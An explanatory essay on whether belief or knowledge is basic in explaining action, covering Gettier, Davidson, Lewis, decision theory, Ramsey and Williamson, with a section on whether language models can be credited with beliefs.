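# Belief, knowledge and the explanation of behaviour, in people and in artificial agents

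## Beliefs, desires and knowledge: the basic ideas

People explain what others do by what they believe, want and know. Philosophers disagree about which of these states of mind is basic. Defenders of *belief-desire psychology* hold that beliefs and desires provide the basic explanation of an agent's actions. Defenders of a *knowledge-first* approach deny that knowledge is belief with something added, and try to understand belief in terms of knowledge. Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false. The dispute began with human beings, but it now also affects how to understand artificial systems, because researchers have begun to ask whether those systems believe or know anything.

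Suppose Nadia is about to leave for the airport when she goes back upstairs and opens her desk drawer. A friend might explain that she wanted her passport and believed it was in the drawer, or that she wanted her passport and *knew* it was there. In conversation, hardly anyone would notice the change of verb. But if Nadia's husband had packed the passport in a suitcase that morning without telling her, she would still have opened the drawer, and only the explanation by belief would be correct. She cannot know that the passport is in the drawer when it is in the suitcase.

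The difference between belief and knowledge affects how much of the world belongs in an account of someone's mind. If Nadia's belief and desire are enough to explain why she went upstairs, then the passport's actual location affects only whether she succeeds, and psychology could manage without knowledge. But if her knowledge explains something that her belief leaves out, then some of the states that explain behaviour involve the agent's surroundings, and a complete description of what is going on inside the agent's head would miss them.

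### Attitudes and their contents

Believing, wanting and knowing are *propositional attitudes*, states directed at something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form for reporting one as "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P a sentence expressing a proposition. An example is "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". A proposition is roughly what two sentences share when they mean the same thing, like "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss".

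To believe something, in the sense used here, is just to take it to be the case. The word does not imply faith or doubt, as it can in everyday English, and belief does not require conscious thought. Nearly every adult believes that she has a head, though she may go for years without thinking about it.

The *content* of an attitude is what the attitude is about, the part that follows the word "that". Attitude and content can vary separately, a point Williamson (2022) uses often in *Where Did It Come From?*. Nadia could keep the attitude and change the content by believing that the passport is in the suitcase instead of the drawer. She could also keep the content and change the attitude by wanting the passport to be in the drawer without believing that it is. The distinction matters because a person's surroundings might affect either. According to content externalism, what a thought is about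 can depend on the thinker's surroundings. A further claim is that surroundings also help determine whether the thinker knows something or merely believes it.

Beliefs and desires explain behaviour together. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows this will predict that he will stay away. If he didn't want to avoid her, the news would give him no reason to stay at home, and if he didn't believe she would be there, his desire would give him no reason to avoid this party in particular.

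Belief and desire differ in their *direction of fit*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) traces the idea to a comparison in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what goes into the basket. The two lists may be identical, but if the basket doesn't match them, the shopper corrects the basket while the detective corrects his list. Belief resembles the detective's list. If the passport is not where Nadia believes it to be, her belief is false and she ought to change her mind. Desire resembles the shopper's list. If the passport is not where she wants it to be, her desire is unsatisfied, not false, and the remedy is to move the passport. Some states, such as imagining, don't fit this scheme. A child who imagines that a banana is a telephone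 is not mistaken about the banana, nor is she trying to turn it into a telephone.

### Factive attitudes

Knowledge and belief have the same direction of fit, but knowledge is usually said to differ from belief in being *factive*. Nagel (2017), in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution*, adopts Williamson's definition as the standard one among philosophers, on which an attitude is factive "if and only if, necessarily, one has it only to truths". Knowing, seeing, realising and being aware that something is the case are all factive. Believing, thinking, hoping and expecting are not, and neither is being sure, because a person can be completely sure of something false.

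Because the definition includes the word "necessarily", belief would not be factive even in a cautious chemist who happened to have only true beliefs about chemistry. She could have held the same attitude towards a falsehood. "Non-factive" does not mean "false", since belief is a single kind of state whose contents may be true or false.

Nagel illustrates the contrast between belief and knowledge with a set-up from developmental psychology. An agent sees a ball in a basket, and somebody moves it elsewhere while she is not looking. She still believes that the ball is in the basket, and an observer should expect her to reach for it there, just as she would have before. But she no longer knows that it is there, because it has been moved. She need not have noticed any change in herself, and if someone asked her, she would sincerely say that she knew where the ball was.

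Ordinary grammar reflects the difference. "Alice thinks that she is late, but she is wrong" is a perfectly good sentence, while "Bob knows that he is late, but he is not late" sounds like a contradiction. Denials behave differently too. Someone who remarks that Bob doesn't know he is late still conveys that Bob is late; someone who remarks that Alice doesn't think she is late conveys nothing about the time. Linguists, as Nagel explains, reserve the word "factive" for verbs that take the truth of what follows for granted in this way, which is a stricter usage than the philosophers'. (Williamson's wider definition is the one in use here.)

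Knowledge also differs from belief in that one can know *where* the ball is, or *whether* it has moved, but cannot believe where it is. This lets a speaker credit someone with knowledge that the speaker lacks. If you can see into a box from your chair, I can say that you know what is in it without knowing myself. To credit you with a particular belief about the box, I would have to say what you believe.

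Some philosophers deny that knowledge is factive, and *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state* refers to several recent defences of this view. It remains a minority position, and both sides in the dispute between belief-first and knowledge-first philosophers normally assume that knowledge is factive.

### Justified true belief and Gettier's case

Adding truth to belief does not yet give knowledge. A wishful thinker who feels certain that her lottery ticket will win, and whose ticket then does win, had a true belief before the draw and no knowledge. The natural repair is to ask for good reasons as well. The resulting definition has three conditions. A person S knows that P if and only if

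1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S has justification for believing that P.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, noted that Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer had given definitions similar to this one, and argued that the definition fails. He relied on two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if S is justified in believing P, P entails Q, and S accepts Q because she has deduced it from P, then S is also justified in believing Q.

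Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of this. His conclusion meets all three conditions, since it is true, he believes it, and he deduced it from something for which he had strong evidence. Yet he does not know it, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket, and it is true because of the coins in his own.

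Philosophers now use the name *Gettier case* for any case in which a justified true belief falls short of knowledge because it is true by luck. Gettier's argument is narrower than its reputation suggests, since it is compatible with the claims that knowledge requires truth and belief, and with a better definition that adds a fourth condition. The two camps disagree about, among other things, whether such a definition exists.

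Smith's case also differs from Nadia's when her passport is in the suitcase. His belief is true and hers is false, though neither of them has knowledge. To find out whether knowledge explains more than belief does, we therefore need to compare it with both false belief and true belief that is not knowledge. If we compared it only with false belief, any advantage we found might come from truth alone.

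Philosophers disagree about how old the three-part definition is. Gettier thought that Plato was considering something like it in the *Theaetetus* and perhaps accepting it in the *Meno*. Williamson replies that Plato considered it but never endorsed it, and he thinks it is a legend that the definition was standard until 1963.

### Three senses in which a state can be basic

The claim that belief is basic, or that knowledge is, runs together at least three questions.

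The *question of explanation* is which state we have to cite to explain behaviour, as in the case of Nadia and the drawer. The *question of definition* is whether one state can be defined in terms of the other, for example knowledge as belief that meets further conditions. This is closely tied to whether knowing is a state of mind in its own right. If knowledge is belief plus truth plus something more, only the belief seems to belong to the mind, because the truth of Nadia's belief about her passport depends on what is in the drawer. The *question of attribution* is which state people credit one another with first, for example which one children learn to recognise earlier, or which one other animals can keep track of. It concerns the observer's abilities, whichever state the person observed is in.

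Answering one of these questions does not necessarily settle the others. Children recognise dogs long before they have the concept of a mammal, even though biologists define dogs as a kind of mammal. Likewise, children might recognise knowledge before belief even if knowledge turned out to be definable as a kind of belief. Someone could also hold that knowledge has no definition and still think that beliefs and desires alone explain action.

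People mix these questions together, sometimes with good reason. In *Knowledge as a mental state*, Nagel (2011) reports that psychologists routinely count knowledge as a mental state, while most contemporary philosophers do not. She traces this partly to the view that we understand action by attributing beliefs, so an answer to the question of explanation shapes an answer to the question of definition. Her own argument that knowledge is a mental state draws on evidence about how people attribute mental states. In *What Does Knowledge Explain?*, Butterfill (2013) separates the questions again, replying that knowledge may well be a mental state even if Nagel is wrong that recognising beliefs depends on having a concept of knowledge.

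The title *Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021) could be read as an answer to any of the three questions, but the article's main claim is about attribution. Drawing a conclusion from that claim about what knowledge is requires an extra premise. *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)* openly defends one, a principle that leads from findings about how the brain handles knowledge to a conclusion about knowledge itself. The name "knowledge-first" also covers different claims. Simion, in *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, lists about a dozen and points out that many are independent of one another, so a philosopher can accept some and reject the rest.

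### Language models, and what it is to credit one with a belief

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text and then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Training sets the model's *weights*, the large set of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Many runs can share one set of weights, and each run, with its own text in its context, is a *model instance*.

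Because of this distinction, a question about a model's beliefs can be about its weights or about a single instance. Suppose one traveller tells an assistant that her flight leaves at six, and another tells the same model in a separate conversation that his leaves at nine. The weights are the same in both conversations, so if anything here has a belief about a departure time, it is the instance. A belief that Paris is the capital of France is more plausibly stored in the weights and shared by all instances. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) accordingly ask, as a separate question, how beliefs develop within a single instance as it reasons.

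To attribute a belief to a system is to claim that the system has it, and the claim may be false. People also speak *as if* things had beliefs and desires, without claiming that they do. A driver who complains that her car doesn't want to start is reporting a fault in the car. When people say that a language model believes or wants something, it is often hard to tell whether they mean it literally, and some of the difficulty is philosophical. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way is a believer in the full sense, though many of his readers have taken the stance to be a sophisticated version of speaking as if.

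Smolin and Wilder begin by asking whether the concept of belief is useful for describing a model. They infer a single hidden quantity from the model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief (which philosophers call a *credence* and write as a probability between 0 and 1), and test whether an observer can use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. Successful prediction would show that the concept is useful. Whether it would also show that the model has beliefs depends on what having a belief requires, and theories disagree about that.

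Changing the vocabulary does not avoid the problem. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) presents an imagined exchange in which a speaker meets so much resistance to the word "beliefs" that he offers "subjective distributions" instead, and is then told that "subjective" implies a person. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a neater approach, writing "belief*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness, though he expects that people will forgivably forget to pronounce the asterisk. This separates the issue of belief from that of consciousness but leaves open which systems have belief*.

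Saying that an agent knows something claims more than saying that it believes it. Suppose an AI assistant is in Nadia's place and opens a folder to fetch her passport scan, but another program moved the scan a minute earlier. One person might explain the assistant's action by saying that it believed the scan was there, while another might deny that it believed anything. If the scan had still been there, someone might have said that the assistant knew where it was, which would have been a claim about the folder as well as the software.

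Three questions remain. Do beliefs and desires provide the basic explanation of what agents do, or does knowledge, and in which of the three senses of "basic"? How much of that dispute is about whether states of mind can depend on a subject's surroundings? And would choosing a different theory change whether we should credit AI systems with beliefs, desires and knowledge?

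## How beliefs and desires explain action

If a friend says that Nadia went upstairs because she wanted her passport and believed it was in the drawer, the friend is explaining both why going seemed worthwhile to her and what made her go. On the dominant view in the philosophy of action, the same desire and belief give her a reason to act and also cause her to act. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the classic defence of this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

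### Reasons as causes

Davidson explained an action by its *primary reason*, which consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include ordinary desires, a sense of duty, tastes and passing whims, and a person can have one without judging that the action is a good idea. In one of Davidson's examples, a man has a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint but doesn't think it worth doing, even when he gives in.

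A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside that somebody is home. For Davidson, flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, which we can describe in several ways. The man's wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

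When Davidson wrote, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus. His main argument starts from the fact that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A man may want to lose weight and think that exercise would help, yet go running every morning only because he enjoys his neighbour's company. Davidson's explanation was that the reason someone acts for is the one that causes the action, and he thought no rival had a satisfactory alternative.

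People can be wrong about why they themselves acted. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and the poisoner may be mistaken about which motive made him do it. If reasons only showed an action in a favourable light, it would be hard to see what his mistake was, since he has both motives.

One objection to the view that reasons cause actions was that causes require laws, and no strict laws connect reasons with actions. Davidson agreed that there are no such laws, but argued that reasons can still be causes. Anyone who sees a rock hit a window can be certain that the rock broke it, without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Davidson held that if one event causes another, *some* law must cover the two events under some description, but for reasons and actions that description might be neurological.

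A harder problem is that a belief and a desire can cause the action they favour, but in the wrong way. A waiter wants to humiliate a rude customer and believes that spilling soup on him would do it. The thought unnerves the waiter so much that his hand shakes and he spills the soup. His belief and desire caused the spill, but he didn't spill the soup for that reason. Davidson himself warned that his two conditions for acting for a reason, a suitable belief and desire and a causal link, were not sufficient. Williamson thinks that attempts to analyse intentional action in terms of intention, bodily movement and causation fail much as attempts to analyse knowledge in terms of belief do.

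### Beliefs and desires as causal roles

Davidson's article relies on belief and desire without defining them. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis proposed defining them by their causes and effects, and introduced the idea with a detective story.

Suppose a detective tells a group of listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. He says that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The names are new to the listeners, who know only what the detective tells them about X, Y and Z. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did everything the story says X, Y and Z did, and that no other three people fit, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

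Lewis suggested that words for states of mind work like the detective's names. The story in this case is the stock of platitudes about the mind that everyone knows, and knows everyone else to know, for instance that people tend to look for what they want where they believe it to be. Join all the platitudes into one long sentence, T(belief, desire, pain, …), and put a variable in place of each mental word. The words that remain describe stimuli, bodily movements and causal relations. The definition is then:

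belief, desire, pain, … = the states x, y, z, … for which T(x, y, z, …) is true

Nobody can explain what a belief does without mentioning desires, or vice versa. Defining the terms separately would therefore be circular, but Lewis avoids this by defining them all at once.

A mental state can deserve its name even if it fills its role imperfectly. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, therefore allowed for a totally and incurably paralysed person who has a rich mental life but no behaviour to show for it. The definition also leaves open what fills the role. Lewis expected it to be a pattern of neural activity in human beings, but the definition also allows a pattern of currents on a silicon chip, or something going on in a vast collection of beer cans.

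Lewis and Davidson both treat beliefs and desires as causes, but they differ over laws. For Lewis, saying that Nadia believes something implies that she has a state which fits the platitudes, at least roughly, so an explanation of her behaviour already includes laws. Davidson thought that everyday generalisations about reasons could never be refined into laws that reliably predict action, since an agent usually has several conflicting reasons. He wrote that any serious predictive theory would need a way to weigh them.

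### Degrees of belief and expected utility

Decision theory replaces plain belief with credence, or degree of belief, and plain desire with *utility*, a number for how good or bad the agent considers an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will occur. According to the theory, agents, or at least rational ones, choose the option with the highest expected utility.

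Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her credence that it will rain is 0.3. Getting soaked would lower her utility by 10 units, and carrying the umbrella would lower it by 2 whether or not it rains. Her expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 if she leaves the umbrella behind and 2 if she takes it, so she takes it. The two options are equal when her credence in rain is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, so she would leave the umbrella at home if her credence were lower than that.

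An observer can now predict how she would respond to changes. If a new forecast brought her credence down to 0.1, she would leave the umbrella behind. She would also leave it if her credence stayed at 0.3 but she had put on an old coat, so that a soaking would lower her utility by only 5. The belief and the desire affect her action separately, as they did when she went upstairs, but now their strengths matter too.

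It is harder to reason backwards from a choice to the beliefs and desires that produced it. Suppose Nadia's credence in rain is only 0.15, but she hates getting wet twice as much, so that a soaking has a disutility of 20. The expected disutility of leaving the umbrella is 0.15 × 20, which is again 3. Carrying it has a disutility of only 2, so she takes it. An observer who sees her take it and knows the disutility of carrying it can infer only that her credence multiplied by the disutility of a soaking is at least 2. Someone who is confident it will rain but doesn't much mind getting wet can make the same choice as someone who doubts it will rain but dreads getting wet.

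### Recovering credences from choices

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey saw a way round this in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. The paper sketches a method for measuring credences empirically, as Elliott explains in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*. Ramsey's method measures desires first, using a proposition whose truth the agent doesn't care about in itself. He called such a proposition *ethically neutral*.

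Suppose that Nadia prefers a concert to a film, but is indifferent between "concert if this coin lands heads, film if tails" and "film if heads, concert if tails". Then her credence in heads must be 0.5, because if she thought either side more likely, she would want the concert to go with that side. An observer can now use the coin to measure her utilities. If she is indifferent between a good dinner and a toss of the coin for either the concert or the film, the dinner lies exactly halfway between them in utility. By repeating this with other prizes, the observer can build up a scale of utilities, say from 0 to 100.

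The observer can then measure Nadia's credence in rain by offering her a choice between a certain prize worth 30 and a gamble that pays a prize worth 100 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If she is indifferent, her credence in rain is 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3. If her credence were 0.15, the gamble would be worth only 15 to her, and she would take the certain prize. So the two versions of Nadia who made the same choice about the umbrella make different choices here.

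*Representation theorems* make this idea general. They show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there are credences and utilities such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. In the standard versions, the credences are unique, and so are the utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit (as with Celsius and Fahrenheit). So a whole pattern of preferences can determine an agent's credences and utilities, even though a single choice, as in the umbrella case, cannot.

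The conditions are demanding, though. Given any two options, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent between them, even if the options are gambles that nobody will ever offer her. Her preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. And when two gambles have the same result in some event, that shared result must not affect which of them she prefers. Real people often violate this last condition. Ramsey's method also requires an ethically neutral proposition in which she has credence 0.5, though Elliott has proved a theorem that does not require ethical neutrality.

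Another, less obvious assumption is that each prize is worth as much to Nadia in the rain as in the dry. Without it, we could give her a credence of 0.15 in rain instead of 0.3, double the utility of everything that happens to her when it rains, and multiply the utility of everything that happens when it is dry by 14/17. Since 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 and 0.85 × 14/17 = 0.7, every gamble on the weather would have the same expected utility, and no choice among such gambles could show which pair of credences and utilities is hers. The uniqueness in the theorem therefore depends partly on a restriction on her desires that her choices alone don't justify.

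There may still be a fact about what Nadia believes, because her choices are only part of the evidence. If she has just read a forecast giving a 30 per cent chance of rain, and she generally trusts forecasts, that favours 0.3 over 0.15. Lewis's definition can use this evidence, since a belief's causal role includes what typically produces it as well as what it leads to. He later posed the general problem by asking how far all the physical facts about an imagined man called Karl, which include far more than his choices, settle what Karl believes and desires. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott defends Lewis's answer against what he regards as widespread misunderstandings.

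In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript written in 1929, Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability. He now took the laws of probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

### Why truth seems to do no work

Nadia's calculation does not include whether it actually rains, so her credence of 0.3 and her dislike of getting wet lead her to take the umbrella whether the day turns out dry or wet. This is the main argument for treating belief rather than knowledge as basic in the explanation of action, and it applies to plain belief as well as to credence.

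Nadia likewise opens the drawer whether the passport is in it or her husband has secretly packed it. On this argument, her belief explains her behaviour because it is what the two cases have in common. Davidson makes the same point about someone who steps on another person's toes because he thinks that person stepped on his. Even if he is wrong, Davidson writes, "the belief alone, true or false, explains my action".

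The argument is convincing for an action as short as opening a drawer, but less clearly so for actions that we describe by their results. Nadia fetches her passport only if it is in the drawer, so her belief and desire can't fully explain her fetching it. A defender of belief-desire psychology can reply that her states of mind explain why she tries, and that she succeeds because of where the passport is. The argument also doesn't settle cases where an action takes longer and the agent has time to discover a mistake, such as that of Williamson's burglar, who keeps searching a house for a diamond.

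The argument also has a gap. Even if a false belief would have had the same effect, Nadia's knowledge may still have caused her to go upstairs, just as a match can start a fire that a spark would also have started. To close the gap, the defender of belief needs a principle about which features of a cause belong in the explanation. A natural one leaves out any feature whose removal would have made no difference. Nadia would still have gone upstairs if her belief had been false, but not if she had lacked it, so the principle keeps the belief in the explanation and leaves out its truth. The principle is reasonable, but someone who thinks that knowledge explains action can dispute it.

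### The mother looking for her baby

Williamson has another objection, to decision theory in particular. He imagines a mother searching for her baby. A decision theorist explains her search by saying that she greatly prefers the baby being found to its being lost, and has a much higher credence in its being upstairs than downstairs. If she reasoned this way herself, she would start from premises like "I greatly prefer my baby being found" and "I have a much higher credence in my baby being upstairs". But a mother in this position is thinking about the baby and where it might be, and hardly at all about herself.

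Even if she is unselfish, and her preferences give more weight to the baby's welfare than to her own, her reason for searching would still be a fact about her preferences. Williamson also rejects the objection that real people seldom put their reasoning into words, because decision theorists usually offer their theory as an account of *ideally* rational agents, and an ideally rational agent should be able to state her reasons. In a companion case, Williamson considers someone who sees a child drowning in a pond and needs the premise "I want her not to drown" before he decides to help. Williamson suggests that "She mustn't drown" would be a better premise.

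The obvious reply is that the decision theorist is describing the mother's reasoning, not supplying its premises. Likewise, when we say that the mother went upstairs because she believed the baby was there, we don't imply that she reasoned from "I believe the baby is upstairs". She reasoned from "The baby is upstairs", and her belief consists in her taking that to be so. Explanations by knowledge work the same way, since a mother who *knows* that the baby is upstairs doesn't normally start from "I know that the baby is upstairs" either. If changing "she" to "I" were enough to refute a psychological explanation, it would refute Williamson's own explanations too.

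Davidson had already drawn much the same distinction. He thought that we can always set out a primary reason as a short argument with premises and a conclusion, but he regarded the argument as part of an analysis of acting for a reason, not as a record of what went through the agent's mind. He also noticed that people often give their reasons by mentioning facts about the world. Someone who says "It will soothe your nerves" as he pours a drink explains his action as well as he would by reporting what he wants.

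This reply answers the charge of self-absorption but leaves a difficulty about degrees of belief. If the mother believes outright that the baby is upstairs, her premise is that the baby is upstairs. If her credence is 0.5, she can't assume either that the baby is upstairs or that it isn't. She might start from "It's as likely as not that the baby is upstairs", which is at least about the baby. Williamson would accept this, since he doesn't object to calculating expected utilities, provided that the probabilities are probabilities on the available evidence and the utilities measure what is really good. But then her premise is something she can believe outright and be wrong about, not just a report of her credence.

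A decision theorist could answer that credences can guide action without premises. The mother's confidence that the baby is upstairs might make her readier to look there first, without her thinking about likelihoods. This seems right as an account of what causes her search, and it fits Ramsey's later reading, on which the mathematics is a standard of consistency. It is less satisfying as an account of her reasons. Williamson points out that we judge ordinary reasoning by whether the truth of the premises supports the truth of the conclusion, and it isn't obvious how to apply that test when there are no premises.

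Williamson's own solution is to treat desires as a kind of belief, so that for the mother, wanting to find the baby might just be believing that it would be good to find it. She then has a premise about the world, whereas decision theory gives her only a preference. The proposal also explains how a desire can be mistaken, as when sheep want to eat iris, which is poisonous to them. Williamson acknowledges that the proposal is very controversial, and he allows that someone can believe that eating would be good and still not want to eat.

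None of this shows that knowledge is more basic than belief. If the baby has crawled downstairs without the mother noticing, she still reasons from "The baby is upstairs" and goes up to look. Her premise is false, even though it is about the baby and not about herself.

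## The claim that knowing is a state of mind in its own right

In *A State of Mind*, the opening chapter of *Knowledge and its Limits*, Williamson (2000) argues that knowing is a state of mind in the same full sense as believing, wanting or being in pain. Most philosophers instead count Nadia's belief about her passport as a state of her mind, but not her knowledge.

Williamson claims that there is a state of mind such that a person knows something if and only if she is in it. This is stronger than the claim that knowing *involves* a state of mind, which anyone who thinks that knowledge requires belief accepts. He thinks there is no such state for true belief. If Nadia believes that it is raining, and it is, her state of mind is the belief, and the weather makes it true. There is no further state of mind of believing truly that it is raining, just as there is no special state of mind of believing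 that it is raining while Rome burns.

This result looks odd. Anyone who knows something has a true belief, and anyone who has a true belief has a belief, yet on this view knowing and believing are states of mind and having a true belief is not. Williamson answers with a comparison from geometry. Every equilateral triangle is a triangle whose sides look equal to the naked eye, and anything that fits this description is a triangle. Being equilateral and being a triangle are geometrical properties, but having sides that look equal is not, because it depends on human eyesight.

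Williamson also holds that knowledge cannot be defined in terms of belief but entails it, and that a belief which falls short of knowledge is defective. A philosopher can accept some of these claims without the others. H. A. Prichard, an Oxford philosopher of the early twentieth century, agreed that knowing is a state of mind but thought that someone who knows a thing does not believe it. Williamson thinks that causation has no definition either, but it does not follow that causing is a state of mind. And a belief could be a failed attempt at knowledge even if knowledge were belief with something added, just as a missed shot is a failed attempt at a goal even though a goal is a shot that goes in.

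### The most general factive attitude

Seeing or remembering that something is so is factive, and so is knowing it. All three are also states, whereas forgetting is a process. The difference between states and processes shows in English grammar, where we can say "She is proving that there are infinitely many primes" but not "She is knowing that there are infinitely many primes". Williamson proposes that knowing is the *most general factive attitude that is a state*, the one a person has towards a proposition if she has any such attitude towards it. If Nadia sees or remembers that the passport is in the drawer, she knows that it is. Similarly, a thing is coloured if it is red, green or any other colour, including colours without names.

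He makes this precise by describing the verbs that express such attitudes. They attribute a factive attitude that is a state, and their meaning is not built up from the meanings of simpler expressions. Call these *factive verbs* for the moment. The account then consists of two principles:

1. "Know" is a factive verb.
2. If any factive verb applies to a person and a proposition, "know" applies to them too.

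Any verb that satisfies both principles is logically equivalent to "know". Suppose a verb "schnow" satisfies both. Since "know" is a factive verb, the second principle for "schnow" implies that whoever knows something schnows it. Since "schnow" is also a factive verb, the second principle for "know" implies that whoever schnows something knows it.

The requirement that the verb have a simple meaning excludes "believe truly". Without it, every true belief would be knowledge, including Smith's belief about the man with ten coins in his pocket. But a philosopher who suspects that "know" has a hidden definition will deny that it meets the requirement. So the account assumes that knowledge has no definition when it describes the place of knowledge among other attitudes, and someone who doubts that assumption would need to be given a separate argument for it.

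Some philosophers have also denied the second principle. Suppose a woman has good evidence that she is hallucinating, looks out of the window at real rain, and refuses to believe her eyes. She seems to see that it is raining without knowing it. Williamson replies that she sees the rain but does not see *that it is raining*, just as someone who has never heard of chess can watch Olga playing it without seeing that she is playing chess. This is a natural way to describe the woman. But the case doesn't provide an independent test of the principle, because Williamson says she fails to see that it is raining on the grounds that she doesn't know that what she sees is rain.

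### Does knowledge have a definition?

After Gettier's 1963 article, philosophers proposed ever more complicated definitions of knowledge, and others found ever more complicated counterexamples. Williamson takes this record as evidence that there is no definition to find. He adds that a long, improvised definition would make it hard to understand why people care so much about knowing.

He also sees no reason to have expected a definition. Knowledge requires truth and, he assumes, belief, but it doesn't follow that adding some third condition would define it. Being red requires being coloured, for example, yet the only conditions that can be added to "coloured" to give "red" are ones that mention red, such as "red if coloured".

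He also has a more direct argument. The concept of truth is not a mental concept, because it makes no reference to a thinker. If a concept is a combination of several others, it is purely mental only if all of them are. The usual definitions of knowledge all include truth, so if the concept of knowledge is purely mental, they are all wrong. The reasoning is valid, but a defender of the usual definitions can conclude instead that the concept of knowledge is not purely mental. The choice between these conclusions then depends on the record of failed definitions, which suggests only that we can't state what knowledge adds to belief. Knowledge could still add something outside the mind.

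Quassim Cassam objected that Williamson had defined knowledge after all. Williamson explains what a factive verb is without using the concept of knowledge, and then explains knowledge as the most general attitude such a verb can express, so factive verbs seem to be the more basic notion. Black (2010) describes the exchange in a review of *Williamson on Knowledge*, a volume of critical essays with Williamson's replies. Williamson answered that there are two kinds of explanation. A *working explanation* says enough for someone to start using a word, and a parent can give one for "know" through examples, without mentioning factive verbs. A *theorising explanation* describes a concept's underlying nature, and he thinks a good one for either notion has to use the other. Moretti, in another review of the volume, expected many readers to find this plausible, though he wanted more examples. The reply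 seems to answer the objection well enough, since two notions can help explain each other without either being more basic.

### Belief without knowledge, and knowledge without belief

If knowledge is not a kind of belief with extra features, perhaps we should understand belief through knowledge. Williamson considers the suggestion that to believe something is to have an attitude to it that one cannot tell apart from knowing. This condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for belief. A simple creature with no concept of knowledge can't tell its desire for food to be present from knowledge that food is present, but it doesn't therefore believe that there is food. And someone who believes in a god by a conscious leap of faith can tell her belief from knowledge, because she is well aware that she does not know.

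Williamson prefers the looser idea that to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it, above all by relying on it in deciding what to do. Nadia goes upstairs on the assumption that the passport is in the drawer, just as she would if she knew it was there. "Mere believing", he writes, "is a kind of botched knowing." In *Knowledge First*, Williamson (2014) adds that beliefs come from capacities whose function is to produce knowledge. When something goes wrong, the belief may still be true, just as a man whose scheme for getting rich fails may still become rich through a chain of events he did not intend.

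This account holds only roughly. A barrister can rely on her client's innocence throughout a trial, and plan every question around it, without believing in it. Perhaps she doesn't rely on it in *all* her decisions, such as whether to lend him money, but then Williamson would need to specify how much reliance is enough for belief. He doesn't claim to have an exact definition of belief or knowledge.

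Williamson assumes that people believe whatever they know, though he thinks this is less obvious than the claim that whatever they know is true. The standard challenge to this assumption comes from Colin Radford's article "Knowledge—by Examples" (1966). In Williamson's version, a student sits a history exam and thinks she is guessing, but she reliably gives correct dates because of lessons she has forgotten. It is not an obvious misuse of English to say that she knows the battle of Agincourt was in 1415 but doesn't believe it.

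Williamson doubts that the example is clear on either point. If her teachers had taught her the wrong dates and she had repeated them just as hesitantly, he argues, she would have been in a state at least somewhat like belief, and she is in the same state when the dates are right. She is also not much disposed to rely on her answer, which he thinks counts equally against her believing it and her knowing it.

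In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2013), Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel tested whether people with no stake in the theory would attribute knowledge without belief. In one story, a student called Kate has revised hard but panics over the last question of her exam. She writes down the correct year of Queen Elizabeth's death while feeling that she is only guessing. Most participants asked whether Kate knew the date said that she did, but far fewer of those asked whether she believed it said yes. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (2013) that "believe" can refer either to what a person has in mind at the moment or to information she has stored and can draw on. When their questions brought out the second meaning, people tended to credit the student with belief as well as knowledge.

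The question here is about stored belief, so the reply makes the original survey much weaker evidence. It doesn't quite settle the matter, though. Kate has the date stored but wouldn't bet much on it, and if believing something requires being ready to rely on it, having the date stored isn't enough for her to believe it.

Prichard's view that knowing *excludes* believing is much less plausible. If a colleague tells Nadia that the airport train is cancelled, whether the colleague knew this partly determines whether Nadia comes to know it, but not whether she comes to believe it. If knowing excluded believing, whether Nadia believed what she heard would also depend partly on whether the colleague knew it.

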